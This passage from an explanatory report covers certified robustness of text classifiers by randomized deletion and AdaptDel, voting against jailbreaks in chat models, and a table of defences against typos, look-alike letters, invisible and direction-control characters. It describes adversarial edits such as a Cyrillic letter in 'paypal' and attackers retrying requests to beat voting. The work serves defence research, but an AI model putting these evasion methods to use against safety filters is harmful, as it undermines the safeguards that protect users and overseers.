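If an attacker replaces one token, only the copies in which that token survives are affected. With a deletion rate of 90%, that is one copy in ten. If the attacker replaces r tokens, all of them disappear from a share 0.9^r of the copies. Suppose a share μ of the copies of the original text received the winning label. After the attack, the share is still at least

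μ − (1 − 0.9^r)

With two possible labels and μ = 0.95, five replacements leave the winning label with at least 54% of the votes, but six could reduce its share to 48%. The certificate therefore covers five replacements. It also covers five insertions, five deletions or a mixture totalling five edits, because these do no more harm than replacements in this calculation.

A program can't test every possible deletion, so it estimates μ from a sample. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated level of confidence. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it. Running the classifier thousands of times for one text is practical for RoBERTa, the older model they tested, but requires a lot of computation for a large chat model.

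AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts, which usually contain more clues to the right label. If a text of average length has 200 tokens and loses 90% of them, a text of 1,000 tokens loses 98%, so about 20 tokens remain in both cases. The proof is harder than for a fixed deletion rate, because an attacker who inserts tokens also changes the rate.

On four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, AdaptDel and a tuned version of it increased the average certified distance by more than 50% over earlier methods. Accuracy on clean text was at most 2% lower than with those methods. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of texts by up to 20 million.

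These distances count tokens rather than characters. Replacing one "a" in "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter turns the token "pay" into four others, which counts as four token edits (one replacement and three insertions). A certificate for five token edits would therefore cover one such letter but not two. It would also cover edits that reverse the meaning, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for whether meaning is preserved.

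The same method could be applied to a chat model by taking a majority vote of its replies. This works only if a program can count matching replies, as with multiple-choice answers or decisions to refuse, but not with essays that are all worded differently. The deletion rate is a bigger obstacle, because the formula above requires a rate above 50% to certify against even one replaced token. A film review can still sound positive after losing half its words, but a mathematics problem would probably lose numbers needed to solve it.

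Voting may still help without a certificate. Hughes and colleagues found that text requests that had once produced a harmful reply did so again about 30% of the time. If a service generated five replies to such a request and followed the majority, the request would succeed 16% of the time. However, the service would have to generate five replies to every prompt, and an attacker could make up for the lower rate by trying more requests.

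### Defences by kind of edit

Cleaning steps can be combined, since each one removes different edits. In the table, "untested" means the experiments described here didn't cover that pairing of defence and edit.

| Defence | Typos and shuffled letters | Look-alikes | Decorative letters | Invisible characters | Direction controls and backspaces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC normalization | no | no | most styles | no | no | changes some numbers, such as 1½ |
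| deleting invisible characters | no | no | no | yes | no | damages Persian, Sinhala and some emoji |
| converting stray letters to a word's main script | no | only in mixed-script words | no | no | no | may alter words that mix scripts legitimately |
| resolving control characters | no | no | no | no | yes | can reverse Hebrew and Arabic |
| OCR | no | most | untested | yes | yes | translation score 6.2% lower |
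| spelling corrector | some, within narrow limits | untested | untested | untested | untested | 3.9 points of accuracy |
| robust encodings | nearly all, within narrow limits | untested | untested | untested | untested | 8.5 points of accuracy |
| restoration prompt | slight help with light shuffling | untested | untested | partly, if there are few | untested | longer replies |
| LipsLev certificate | 1 or 2 edits, for some texts | same, if the character is in its alphabet | same as look-alikes | same as look-alikes | same as look-alikes | large loss of accuracy; small classifiers only |
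| randomized deletion | a few token edits | a few token edits | a few token edits | a few token edits | a few token edits | thousands of runs per text |
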